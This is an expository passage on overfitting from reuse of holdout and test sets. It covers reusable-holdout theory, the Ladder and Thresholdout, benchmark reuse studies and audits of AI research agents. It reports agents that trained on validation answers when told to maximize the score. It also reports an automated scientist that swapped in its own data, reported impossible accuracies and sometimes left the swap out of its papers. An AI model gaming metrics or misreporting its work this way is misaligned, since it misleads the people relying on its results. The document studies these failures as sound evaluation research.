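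An honest analyst can also overfit to a holdout set. In *The reusable holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015), a simulated analyst had 10,000 training examples, a holdout set of the same size, and 10,000 variables for predicting a yes-or-no label. The variables and labels were all random noise. The analyst kept only variables whose correlation with the label had the same sign and exceeded one standard error in both sets, which seems careful. The analyst then took the 500 of these with the strongest training correlations and combined them by vote to predict each label. The resulting classifier averaged over 63% accuracy on the holdout set across 100 repetitions, but only 50% on fresh data.

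That figure follows from the filter. About 500 of the 10,000 variables pass it by luck, and these have a holdout correlation of about 1.5 standard errors, or 0.015. Adding up the 500 correlations gives about 7.6, against a random spread of $\sqrt{500} \approx 22.4$, and $\Phi(7.6/22.4)$ is 0.63.

### Counting what the search could have learned

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, give a simple way to limit such damage in advance. Call everything the search learns from the selection set its message, and suppose that only $M$ different messages are possible. The argument has four steps:

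1. Before anyone draws the selection set, imagine running the search once for each possible message. This produces at most $M$ final models, and the list doesn't depend on the data.
2. For one fixed model whose score lies between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the measured score is off by more than $\varepsilon$ to $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$.
3. The chance that any model on the list is off by that much is at most $M$ times as large.
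4. Set $2Me^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$ equal to an accepted failure rate $\delta$ and solve for $\varepsilon$.

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error of the final score is then at most

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2M/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With 5,000 questions and $\delta = 0.05$, choosing among 50 candidates fixed in advance gives $M = 50$ and a bound of 2.8 points. If the agent instead receives 50 yes-or-no answers and can change course after each, it could see any of $2^{50}$ sequences of answers, and the bound rises to 6.2 points. If the agent sees 50 exact scores, each with 5,001 possible values, the bound is about 21 points.

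| Tries | Fixed in advance | Adaptive, one yes-or-no answer each | Adaptive, with at most five "yes" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.4 points | 3.3 points | 3.2 points |
| 50 | 2.8 points | 6.2 points | 4.3 points |
| 200 | 3.0 points | 11.9 points | 5.0 points |
| 1,000 | 3.3 points | 26.4 points | 5.8 points |

These are limits on the error at 95% confidence, and the average inflation may be much smaller. But the limits in the third column aren't very loose against a determined attacker. An attacker using majority vote only needs to know whether each list scored above one half. If the attacker also reverses every list that scored below one half, 50 of these yes-or-no answers on 5,000 questions raise the score by 3.2 points on average.

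The last column suggests a remedy. If "yes" is rare, a long sequence of answers carries little information, because the positions of the "yes" answers determine the whole sequence. Dwork and colleagues used this fact to build a procedure called SparseValidate. The analyst may ask any yes-or-no question about the holdout set, such as whether a model has overfit the training data, and the procedure stops after a set number of "yes" answers. With at most $B$ "yes" answers to $m$ questions, there are no more than about $m^B$ possible sequences, compared with $2^m$ without the limit.

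### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt applied the same idea to leaderboards. A competition doesn't need an accurate score for every submission, only for the best one so far. Their algorithm, the Ladder, works like this, with the step size $\eta$ chosen beforehand:

1. Score the new submission on the hidden labels.
2. If it beats the current best score by more than $\eta$, round the new score to the nearest multiple of $\eta$, publish it, and make it the current best.
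3. Otherwise, publish the old best score again.

Suppose the current best is 80% and the step is one point. A submission that scores 80.7% gets back "80%", as would one that scores 60%. A submission that scores 81.4% gets back "81%". The random lists in the attack score around 50%, so the attacker can no longer tell which of them scored slightly above it by luck.

Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so the Ladder can publish at most about $1/\eta$ improvements. This keeps the number of possible messages small even with unlimited submissions. With a well-chosen step, the error grows no faster than $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$, while the ordinary leaderboard's error can grow as $\sqrt{k/n}$.

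In practice nobody knows the right step size in advance, so Blum and Hardt also give a version that sets it automatically. This version compares each new submission with the current best question by question and requires an improvement of at least one standard error of the difference. They attacked it with a modified vote that used only the lists that had raised the best score. The attack produced no more bias than picking the luckiest of $k$ random lists would. Each new record makes the next one harder to reach by luck, so $k$ random lists set only about $\log k$ records.

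They also replayed 1,785 submissions by 200 teams from a Kaggle contest on photo quality. The Ladder's ranking was almost the same as Kaggle's, except that a few of the top ten entries traded places. This is evidence that the Ladder does little harm to a normal competition, but not that this one needed it, because the original leaderboard had hardly overfit.

One person with several accounts can get around the restriction, since each account gets feedback based on its own best score. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the amount of data sufficient for a given accuracy then grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Twenty research agents that share notes about one selection set would pose the same problem, unless they also share a single best score.

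### Thresholdout

The Ladder reports only improvements. Thresholdout, the algorithm in *The reusable holdout*, estimates any average the analyst asks about and adds random noise to hide the details of the holdout set. The analyst can study the training set freely but can reach the holdout set only through Thresholdout, which has a threshold $T$ (for example, 0.01 or 0.04) and a budget $B$.

1. The analyst submits a quantity, such as a model's accuracy or a variable's correlation with the label.
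2. Thresholdout computes its average on the training set and on the holdout set.
3. It adds noise to the threshold and checks whether the two averages differ by more than that.
4. If they don't, it returns the training average, which the analyst already knew.
5. If they do, it returns the holdout average plus fresh noise, and reduces the budget by one.
6. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

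The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics about people without exposing any one of them. An algorithm is differentially private if replacing a single data point changes the probability of any output by at most a small factor, $e^{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ measures the loss of privacy. Anything the analyst computes from private outputs is private too, including the choice of the next question. A question that depends so weakly on each data point can't fit the sample much better than it fits the population. Dwork and colleagues had already shown that adding noise to every answer lets $n$ data points support roughly $n^2$ adaptive questions, up to factors that depend on the accuracy required. But Thresholdout can answer a number of questions exponential in $n$, as long as the training average is misleading for no more than about $n^2$ of them.

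In the experiment on pure noise, Dwork and colleagues set the threshold at 0.04. For most variables the training and holdout correlations differed by less than that, so the analyst got back the training value and learned almost nothing about the holdout set. The analyst's filter therefore no longer favored variables that happened to do well on the holdout set by chance. The final classifier still looked good on the training data, but Thresholdout estimated its accuracy correctly to within about 4 points. In a second experiment, 20 of the variables carried a weak signal, and the analyst still found a good classifier.

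### What no method can do

Even with these methods, a data set can support only a limited number of questions. *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (Hardt and Ullman, 2014) proved that no efficient algorithm can accurately answer more than about $n^3$ adaptive questions from $n$ data points. *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2014) lowered the limit to about $n^2$, which matches what added noise achieves.

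Both proofs construct an opponent that knows the population but not which $n$ points the algorithm holds. The opponent uses a method designed to catch film pirates. A distributor marks each customer's copy differently, choosing the marks so that a copy mixed from several customers' copies still identifies one of them. In the proofs, the data points take the place of the customers and the algorithm's answers take the place of the pirated film. Each answer has to agree roughly with the data, so the answers gradually reveal which points the algorithm holds. Once the opponent has identified nearly all of them, it can ask for the average of a quantity that equals one on those points and zero elsewhere. That average is close to one in the sample but close to zero in the population.

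The result depends on a standard cryptographic assumption, which the opponent needs in order to hide parts of its questions from the algorithm. It also requires the number of variables to grow faster than the logarithm of the number of points, which is a mild condition. When variables far outnumber points, Hardt and Ullman prove a similar limit without the cryptographic assumption, even for algorithms with unlimited computing time. Their example is genetic studies, which may have a few hundred patients and millions of positions in the genome. The Ladder avoids the limit because it doesn't promise an accurate score for every submission.

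*A Minimax Theory for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2016) measures how much adaptive analysis reduces accuracy. Over $k$ adaptive steps, the worst-case squared error of even the best possible procedure grows by a factor of $\sqrt{k}$. After 100 steps, the squared error is ten times as large and the error itself about three times as large.

### Whether the worst case is the right one

No ordinary researcher behaves like the opponent in those proofs, and guarantees that also cover the opponent can be too weak to use. For 1,000 submissions and 5,000 labels, the formula in *The Ladder* guarantees only that the error is at most about 20 points, even with the best step size. Thresholdout's proof is more demanding still. Suppose an analyst wants to ask 1,000 questions, allows ten detections of overfitting, and wants every answer correct to within 5 points with 95% confidence. Putting these numbers into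 the theorem gives a holdout set of about 69 million points. Collecting a separate fresh set for each of the 1,000 questions would take only about 2.1 million. (Dwork and colleagues used looser settings in their experiments and note that they don't intend the proof's values for direct use.)

*Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (2019) calls the failure to beat such simple baselines "a major obstacle" to practical use, and offers tighter bounds that combine several earlier techniques. Thresholdout needs so much data partly because it must return a corrected number whenever it detects overfitting. If yes-or-no answers are enough for the analyst, the counting argument behind SparseValidate requires only about 12,000 data points for the same 1,000 questions and ten failures.

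The theorists also reply that their later methods count only the overfitting that happens, however many adaptive choices the analyst makes. Dwork and colleagues point out that one of their algorithms stops only after a set number of actual failures, so an analyst who isn't trying to overfit can continue much longer than the worst case suggests. Thresholdout's budget works the same way.

Results from adaptive data analysis can also explain why ordinary research might be safe. Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers who use a test set only to check whether their latest model clearly beats the previous best are in effect running the Ladder algorithm by hand. An agent that keeps any change that improves the score does something similar, but it usually sees the exact score as well, and it may keep gains far smaller than the noise. *Natural Analysts in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2019) models the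 analyst's knowledge as a system that changes with each answer according to fixed rules. Depending on those rules, its bounds range from those of the non-adaptive case to those of the fully adaptive one. The framework covers standard training methods such as gradient descent, which helps explain why they overfit less than their many adaptive steps would suggest.

These explanations rest on how people and ordinary algorithms behave. An agent told to raise one number may behave differently, which would make a guarantee that holds for any searcher more useful. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) offers one for self-improving AI systems. Its method, REUSE, compares each proposed change with the current system on a fixed evaluation set and tells the agent only which change it accepted, if any. The comparison uses only the questions on which exactly one of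 the two systems succeeds, and calculates how often coin flips would favour the new system at least as strongly.

REUSE then divides its total error allowance among all the histories that could have led to the current comparison. With eight proposals per round, there are about 80 million possible histories at round 100 after three acceptances. The evidence required to accept a proposal grows only with the logarithm of that number. With 10,000 evaluation questions and two systems that disagree on 5% of them, the smallest gain the test reliably detects is about 0.8 points in the first round and 1.9 points at round 100. REUSE would therefore accept almost none of an agent's real improvements if they were each a few tenths of a point.

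Sun and colleagues tested REUSE in 200-round searches where a small language model proposed changes to a program that classifies forest cover. They ran 30 searches with each of two evaluation-set sizes, 2,000 and 10,000 examples. Up to 20.7% of the changes accepted under other rules brought no real improvement on separate held-out data, compared with none under REUSE. The final systems under REUSE came within 0.04 percentage points of the best alternative.

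Rationing therefore did almost no harm in this experiment, but the agent could get feedback from 20,000 development examples, which REUSE doesn't restrict, and use the evaluation set only to decide what to accept. A loop with a single selection set, like Karpathy's, would first have to split that set in two, leaving less data for each purpose.

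## The case from benchmark research: reuse has done little harm

By 2019, thousands of researchers had spent years tuning models against the same few test sets, with no noise added to the scores and no limit on how often they could check them. If the theorists' worst case were typical, much of the reported progress would have been false. Several groups checked and found that most of it was real.

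### New test sets for old benchmarks

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They took images from the same sources as the originals and reused the labeling instructions. They then used 2,000 new CIFAR-10 images and 10,000 new ImageNet images to test published models from a decade of research.

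Every model did worse on the new test sets, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. Random error in the new samples could explain only about one point, so either the models had overfit to the old test sets or the new images were harder. The best models lost the least, whereas overfitting should have hurt later models most, because they came out of more rounds of tuning on the old test sets.

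| Model | Old test set | New test set | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, best model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, a standard deep network | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 points |
| CIFAR-10, a method older than deep networks | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 points |
| ImageNet, best model | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 points |
| ImageNet, AlexNet (2012) | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 points |

The models ranked almost the same on the new test sets as on the old ones. Each extra point of accuracy on the old CIFAR-10 test set came with about 1.7 extra points on the new one, and each extra point on the old ImageNet test set came with 1.1.

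Part of that 1.7 is a ceiling effect, because accuracies near 100% can't differ by much and a harder test leaves more room for differences. Recht and colleagues got a better fit after converting accuracies with $\Phi^{-1}$, which corrects for this. On that scale, the first and third models in the table are 1.08 apart on both test sets, so the gains on the old test set carried over in full but did not grow.

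The difficulty of the images depended on a small choice in the labeling. Recht and colleagues asked paid workers to select the images in a grid that belonged to a category. They then made three versions of the new ImageNet test set, all correctly labeled. In the first, an average of 73% of workers had selected each image, and models scored 11.8 points lower than on the old test set. In the second, the average was 85% and the drop was 3.2 points. In the third, the average was 93% and models scored 2.1 points higher than on the old test set.

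This experiment couldn't rule out that reuse had inflated every model's score by the same amount. To test that, researchers need a second test set from exactly the same source as the first, with no new labeling.

### Kaggle's hidden scores

Kaggle competitions have such a test set. Kaggle usually splits the hidden data at random, shows competitors their score on the public part, and uses the private part only for the final ranking. The difference between the two scores directly estimates the inflation. Also in 2019, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared the two scores in 120 classification competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*.

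"A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning" looks most closely at 34 Kaggle competitions scored by accuracy. In most of them, the public and private scores differed by no more than two points on average, and the private score was as likely to be higher as the public one. Five competitions had larger gaps, but their test sets were very small or their splits weren't random. Some of the largest competitions received more than 20,000 submissions. Even among the top tenth of those submissions, the public score differed from the private score by only about one point, and in one competition it was lower.

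A more sensitive statistical test did find signs of overfitting, as large gaps were more common than chance would predict, especially among the best entries. Roelofs and colleagues concluded that some competitions had real overfitting, but too little to change the outcome, and suggested 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) still calls these results a deep surprise, given how many teams may enter the same contest.

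Kaggle's competitors had a reason to avoid overfitting to the public score, though, because the private score decides who wins. A research agent told to raise its validation score has no such reason.

### Tuning on the test set on purpose

In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) deliberately broke the textbook rule by selecting models by their test scores. Hyperparameters are the settings a researcher chooses before training, such as how fast the model learns. For each of 40 combinations of model and dataset, they made 30 runs and trained 30 models with random hyperparameters in each run, for a total of 36,000 models. From each run, they selected one model by validation score and one by test score, then compared the two models' test scores.

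Fregonara and colleagues found that picking a model on the test set raised its score by 0.1 to 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and by 0.2 to 2.8 points on four smaller datasets. In 35 of the 40 cases, the increase was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. When they tuned every model on the test set, the ranking stayed the same on three datasets, and one pair of adjacent models swapped places on each of the other two.

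The ranking was much less stable when only one model had this advantage. In that comparison, 18 of the 40 models overtook a rival that had beaten them in a fair one. A leaderboard's ranking can therefore stay stable despite bad practice if everyone does it equally.

Comparing the inflation with ordinary variation between runs understates the harm, because repeating the experiment averages out the variation but not the inflation from choosing on the test set. Random search is also a mild case, because it doesn't use earlier scores to decide what to try next. Fregonara and colleagues expect that methods that learn from earlier results could overfit more.

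### Why reuse may be safer than the worst case

ImageNet's size is part of the explanation. Most researchers use its 50,000 validation images as the test set. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, calculated that this is enough to measure the accuracy of 257,397 models to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence for all of them at once. The calculation assumes that researchers fix the models in advance and that each model is 75.6% accurate, the average for the published models in the study.

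Even this estimate is too pessimistic, because the models resemble each other. Across 66 ImageNet models, an average pair was either both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with 62% if their mistakes were independent. The standard calculation adds up the chances that each model's score is badly off. But when two models get the same images right, an unrepresentative sample distorts both scores, and the sum counts the same error twice. Correcting for this allows about four times as many models to be tested.

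That is less than it sounds, because the error grows slowly with the number of models. Two models that are each right 75.6% of the time and agree on 85% of images have a correlation of about 0.6. By the $\sqrt{1-\rho}$ rule given earlier, this reduces selection luck by about a third. Successive edits of one script probably produce models that are even more alike. Mania and colleagues found high similarity throughout two large automated searches on CIFAR-10.

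ImageNet's many categories also make it hard to overfit. The majority-vote attack on a leaderboard works because some lists of coin flips score noticeably above one half. On a test of $n$ questions, each with $m$ equally likely answers, a random list has an expected score of $1/m$, and for large $m$ the standard deviation is about $1/\sqrt{mn}$. With 50,000 questions, the standard deviation is 0.014 percentage points for 1,000 possible answers, compared with 0.22 for yes-or-no questions. An attacker therefore learns much less about the answers from each score.

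Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, proved that the number of queries needed to inflate a test score by a given amount grows at least in proportion to the number of possible answers. They also built the best attack they could on ImageNet, using a good model's predictions to narrow each image down to a few likely labels. It gained only about 3 points after 5,000 queries, and a researcher is unlikely to do the same by accident. However, yes-or-no tasks lack the protection of having many possible answers, and that protection shrinks when a good model has already ruled out most of them.

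The third explanation applies to any kind of task. As the counting argument for adaptive searches showed, a search can't overfit much if its result is one of only a few possible messages. A description of $k$ bits allows $2^k$ messages, so the error grows with $\sqrt{k/n}$. $k$ would be enormous if the description had to include the millions of numbers inside a trained network, but *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (Arora and Zhang, 2021) points out that another scientist needs only the training recipe to get the same performance.

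"Rip van Winkle's Razor" measures the length of a training recipe as the number of bits an expert referee would need to reproduce the result. The imagined referee has been asleep since the test set was created, and so knows everything discovered before then and nothing since. "Train with momentum 0.9" is enough to describe an older technique, but a newer one must be spelled out, since researchers may have adopted it because it did well on this test set.

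By this measure, the recipe for ResNet-152, a leading image model of 2015, takes 426 bits, or about 426 characters of English. The model's measured error on ImageNet was 4.49%, where an error means the right label wasn't among its five best guesses. The bound guarantees a true error of at most 7.39%, with 95% confidence. These figures assume the referee already knows the design of AlexNet; otherwise the recipe takes 729 bits and the bound rises to 8.49%.

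### The same test on research agents

The thought experiment would require putting a human expert to sleep for ten years. Bertran and colleagues ran a real version with a language model, which can start afresh with no memory of an earlier session.

Their explorer was an agent running Claude Opus, a language model from Anthropic. It edited a training script, trained a model and received its validation score, for up to several hundred rounds. They ran it on eight datasets: census incomes, synthetic gene data, the sentiment of film reviews, CIFAR-10, ImageNet, image generation, text prediction, and human preferences between chatbot replies. The validation sets had 5,000 to 50,000 items, or 5 million tokens for text prediction. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

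Each time the explorer set a new record, a second agent read its logs and summarized the winning recipe in at most 64 tokens, and again in at most 32. Other agents checked drafts of the summary for gaps. A separate agent, the reproducer, then received the final summary and the training data and wrote its own training script. It couldn't see the explorer's code, the logs or any validation score. One summary of an image model listed the layer sizes, learning rate and batch size, and specified no extra image processing.

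The reproducer matched the explorer at 38 of 41 records, with either length of summary. Two failures were on ImageNet and one was on CIFAR-10. On the text task, Bertran and colleagues shortened the summary further. Performance held at 16 tokens and fell sharply at 8, when the summary lost details such as the batch size. With a blank summary, reproducers did only about as well as the explorer's first attempt. The explorer's validation scores also stayed close to its scores on a sealed holdout set.

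In a second experiment, the explorers received only one bit of feedback after each trial, indicating whether the new model had beaten the best so far. (The original Ladder also publishes a rounded score.) On all eight datasets, these explorers did as well on the holdout set as those that saw exact scores, or slightly better.

Such limited feedback also gives a guarantee for the explorer's own model. Bertran and colleagues fixed a maximum of 50 queries and 7 improvements in advance. The first query always counts as an improvement because there is no earlier result to beat. By the $j$-th improvement, the explorer's feedback depends only on which of the other 49 queries produced the other $j-1$ improvements, so there are at most $\binom{49}{j-1}$ possible histories. Using this number as $M$ in the earlier counting bound gives the half-width of the confidence interval. Bertran and colleagues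 divided the total failure rate of 5% equally among the seven improvements, so $\delta = 0.05/7$ for each.

| Improvement | Possible histories | Half-width, 5,000 items | Half-width, 50,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2.4 points | 0.8 points |
| Second | 49 | 3.1 points | 1.0 point |
| Fourth | 18,424 | 3.9 points | 1.2 points |
| Seventh | 13,983,816 | 4.7 points | 1.5 points |

These widths allow for the noise in a score at 50% accuracy, where it is greatest. A score of 94% is less noisy, and a formula that accounts for this shrinks the last CIFAR-10 interval from 4.7 points either way to 2.5 points below the score and 2.0 above it. Across the five classification datasets, the tighter half-widths ran from 0.6 to 2.5 points. The measured gaps between validation and holdout scores ran from 0 to 1.9 points. Where the intervals for an early and a late model don't overlap, the progress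 between them is almost certainly real. But a gap of 1.9 points is larger than many of the single improvements an agent would keep.

Bertran and colleagues then tried to make their method fail. They showed the explorer every validation example with its answer and told it that its only goal was to maximize validation accuracy. For some tasks they also made the validation set much smaller or added wrong labels. The agents soon began to train on the validation data. Of the 102 records they set, 38 had a validation score more than 10% better than the holdout score.

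This kind of advantage shouldn't fit into a short summary. With summaries of 128 tokens, the reproducers did fall short of the explorer at all 38 of these records. They also fell short at 6 of the other 64 records, so 6 of the 44 failed reproductions, about one in seven, were false alarms.

### How much the agent experiments prove

The stress test mainly detected gaming, such as training on the validation answers, which produces much larger gaps than selection luck does. Its thresholds were suited to gaps that large. A reproducer counted as matching the explorer if the explorer's score was no more than 5% better in relative terms, which allows a difference of more than 4 points for a model with 94% accuracy. The 3.2-point best-of-100 inflation in the first section's example would have gone undetected.

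Two of the datasets were too easy to show whether the summary mattered. Reproducers with a blank summary reached 91.1% on film reviews and 79.2% on census incomes. The best models from the one-bit experiment reached 94.3% and 81.9%, less than 5% better in both cases, so the eight successes on those datasets would probably have occurred without any summary. The gene data did test the summary's effect, since a blank summary led to only 61.8% accuracy there, compared with 74.9% for the best one-bit model.

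The ordinary experiments also used large validation sets, where the theory predicts little selection luck anyway. Bertran and colleagues reduced the CIFAR-10 set to 200 images and the ImageNet set to 500, but only in the stress test, where the agents could see the answers. They didn't test an agent that had a neutral instruction and saw only scores from a few hundred examples.

Memory is harder to rule out. Arora and Zhang's referee must know nothing discovered since the test set was made, but Claude learned from years of papers about CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. If it remembers which recipes do well on those images, the short summary and the one-bit feedback don't limit that knowledge. The holdout set may not reveal this, because Bertran and colleagues made the validation and holdout sets for these tasks by splitting the standard evaluation images in half. A recipe that the field has overfit to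 those images would look good on both halves.

Bertran and colleagues reply that the explorers needed many rounds to improve and that reproducers failed with very short summaries, neither of which would happen if the model remembered the best recipe. This is evidence against complete recall, but partial recall could still have helped the model. The synthetic gene data avoids this problem, and all four of its records reproduced, but it is only one dataset. They suggest repeating the test on data collected after the model's training ended.

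The guarantee for short summaries is also weaker than the one for one-bit feedback, because it covers only the reproducer's model. The explorer's own model could still have an inflated score. Even for the reproducer's model, the bound is loose. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 32-token summary and 5,000 validation items, it allows inflation of about 20 points. The evidence from this part of the study therefore comes almost entirely from the successful reproductions.

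### Where tuning does backfire

Small datasets give a less comfortable picture, even without agents. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, asked how often a search replaces a good choice with a worse one. At each step $t$, the search has a current favorite $\lambda_t^*$, the setting with the best validation score so far. Overtuning is the amount by which its true error exceeds that of the best earlier favorite:

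$$\text{ot}_t = \text{test}(\lambda_t^*) - \min_{s \le t}\, \text{test}(\lambda_s^*).$$

To compare tasks, they divide this by the largest true improvement that any favorite made over the first setting. Suppose the first setting has an error of 20%, a later favorite reaches 15%, and the search ends on one with 16%. The search has lost one of the five points it gained, so relative overtuning is 0.2. A value above 1 means that the final choice is worse than the first setting.

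Schneider and colleagues applied this measure to the records of seven large tuning studies, leaving out runs that had barely improved on the first setting. About 60% of the remaining runs had no overtuning, and 70% lost less than a tenth of their gains, but about 10% ended with a worse setting than they started with. These results may slightly overstate overtuning, because the researchers estimated true error on finite test sets, where the best of the earlier favorites looks best partly by luck.

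Overtuning varied widely between studies. One had almost none, while in two others it affected more than half of the runs, and over 15% of runs ended up worse than they started. In an analysis of 14,400 runs, raising the amount of data from 500 to 5,000 examples roughly halved the odds of overtuning. Repeated cross-validation, which averages scores over many splits of the data, also reduced overtuning.

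Adaptive search, which uses earlier scores to pick the next setting, didn't make the outcome clearly worse. It was slightly more likely to overtune than random search, but it lost less when it did. Schneider and colleagues summarize 2025 experiments by Schröder and colleagues on 64 datasets, in which an adaptive method inflated validation scores more than random search did but still chose slightly better models.

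Stable rankings are the best evidence that reuse is harmless, and they depend on everyone searching about equally hard. Companies didn't have equal chances to search on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by users' votes between pairs of answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) documents a policy that let a few favored companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most in the period it covers.

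In the simulations in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, testing ten versions of a model raised the best score by about 100 points. On the usual scale for such ratings, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons. Some of that gain is real progress if one version is better than the others. But the paper also reports experiments on the live leaderboard showing that submitting several versions can give a company an advantage even when the models are identical.

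## The case that leaks and gamed metrics matter more than luck

Audits of AI-run experiments often find that the test is flawed, though researchers who disagree about how much luck a search adds to a score mostly assume it is sound. On this view, the largest false gains come from leaks and gamed metrics, and correcting for the number of trials will not reveal them.

A leak or a gamed metric adds a third term, $b_i$, to the true performance and random error that make up a candidate's score:

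$$\hat{a}_i = \mu_i + b_i + Z_i.$$

A larger test shrinks the error $Z_i$ but not $b_i$. Suppose a leak adds 5 points to one candidate's accuracy. On a 1,000-question test with a standard error of 1.26 points, that is 4 standard errors, far above the 2.5 expected from the best of 100 equally good candidates. On 10,000 questions it is 12.5 standard errors, so collecting more data makes the false gain look more certain. If one of 100 otherwise equal candidates has this leak and the errors are independent, a search that picks the highest score on the 1,000-question test will select it about nine times in ten.

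A leak can make even a single rule, chosen without any search, look profitable. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, tested a rule that buys a stock for a day after good earnings news and bets against it after bad news. When Wang matched headlines to prices by calendar date, the rule earned 0.32% per trade on 2026 data. But 178 of the headlines had come out after the market closed, so the rule was trading on them at prices set before the news came out. When Wang used the true publication times and traded at the next opening, the rule lost 0.07% per trade.

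### An audit of two AI scientists

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) audited Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that can take a project from a research question to a written paper. They invented a task so that neither system could have seen it in training. Each example is a row of colored shapes that either satisfies or breaks a hidden rule, such as one requiring exactly three triangles and a red shape in fourth place.

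Luo and colleagues tested whether the systems trained on the test answers by randomly flipping 20% or 30% of the test labels. A model that had learned the rule perfectly would then score about 80% or 70%, and a much higher score would suggest a leak. In 20 runs of each system, they found no use of test data in training. But the AI Scientist v2 reported impossible scores, with 100% accuracy in three runs and 97% in another, after replacing the data it was given with a smaller sample or with examples of its own. The finished papers sometimes didn't mention the replacement.

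Both systems also chose test sets poorly. The AI Scientist v2 had to choose four of 20 test sets, which had five levels of difficulty. When it could see the best known score for each one, 47% of its choices came from the easiest level, compared with 18% when it couldn't. Agent Laboratory mostly took the first four on the list, whatever they were. Luo and colleagues found no sign that either system deliberately reported whichever metric made its results look best, although both chose metrics arbitrarily.

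Luo and colleagues' clearest result concerns how the systems decide which experiment to build on or report. Both systems compare experiments using an internal reward function, which had access to the test scores. Luo and colleagues took 20 projects and picked five experiments from each, ranked so that the best one scored best on training, validation and test data. They then reversed the test scores, so that the best experiment had the worst test score, and left the training and validation scores unchanged. Each system made 200 selections with the original scores and 200 with the reversed ones.

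| System | Experiment selected | Original test scores | Reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory | Best on training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| Agent Laboratory | Worst on training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | Best on training and validation | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | Worst on training and validation | 0.0% | 49.0% |

If the reward had ignored the test scores, the two columns would be about the same. The experiment shows that test scores influence the choice, but it doesn't measure how much the papers overstate their results, because the reversal created conflicts between validation and test scores that would be rare in practice. It is also odd evidence against counting trials, because the inflation from choosing by test score is ordinary selection luck, and a reader could correct for it if the paper reported how many experiments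 the system had run.

The final paper rarely gives the reader that information. Luo and colleagues built an automated auditor from one of Google's Gemini models and tested it on four pitfalls: poor choice of benchmark, leakage, misuse of metrics, and selection by test score. For each pitfall, it judged 200 projects, half of which had the pitfall. With only the paper, the auditor was right 51% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. With the logs and code as well, it was right 74% of the time. Its accuracy rose from 45.5% to 80% on leakage, and from 53.5% to 70% on selection by test score. Luo and colleagues therefore want journals and conferences to require logs and code with every AI-generated paper.

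Luo and colleagues planted the leakage and metric misuse by editing existing projects, because both were so rare in the systems' own work. Even with the logs, the auditor wrongly flagged 30% of sound projects. If one project in ten had a given flaw, fewer than a quarter of its warnings would be right, which is good enough for deciding what a person should check but not for rejecting papers. The systems also ran on models from 2025 or earlier, and current agents may behave differently, but a reward function with access to test scores would be a design flaw with any model.

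### Models trained on what happened next

Backtests of trading agents have a leak that backtests of older trading programs didn't. A language model that simulates buying Nvidia shares in 2023 may have trained on articles about how far they rose that year. Giving it only news from before each trade doesn't solve this, because the model keeps what it learned in training.

Researchers usually look for this leak by comparing results before and after the model's training cutoff, the date its training data ends. In *Profit Mirage*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) ran five published trading agents on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model with an October 2023 cutoff. They compared two half-year periods, one in 2021 and one in 2024, in which the market rose by nearly the same amount (13.8% and 13.4%). The agents' total returns were 50% to 72% lower in the later period.

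Benhenda (2026) made a similar comparison in *Look-Ahead-Bench*, using five large technology stocks. The models included Pitinf, a commercial family whose developer designed it to exclude information from after January 2020. Holding the five stocks earned about 25% in each period, and the table gives each strategy's return above or below that.

| Strategy | April–September 2021 | July–December 2024 | Change |
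|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +13.8 points | −3.4 points | −17.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +19.3 points | +4.0 points | −15.3 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | +20.7 points | −1.0 point | −21.8 |
| Pitinf-Large | +6.0 points | +7.3 points | +1.3 |
| Buying recent winners | +8.0 points | +5.8 points | −2.2 |
| Random trading | −13.9 points | −24.2 points | −10.3 |

The ordinary models did well in the year they could have trained on and lost most or all of their advantage later, as memorization would predict. But the result of random trading, which can't involve memorization, also fell by 10 points. Five stocks over six months are also very little data. If the difference between a strategy's return and the return from holding the stocks has a volatility of 20% a year, the strategy's advantage over six months has a standard error of about 14 points, and the change in that advantage between two such periods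 has a standard error of about 20 points. Every change in the table is about that size or smaller. The three ordinary models' results agree, but they aren't independent, because the models traded the same stocks in the same months.

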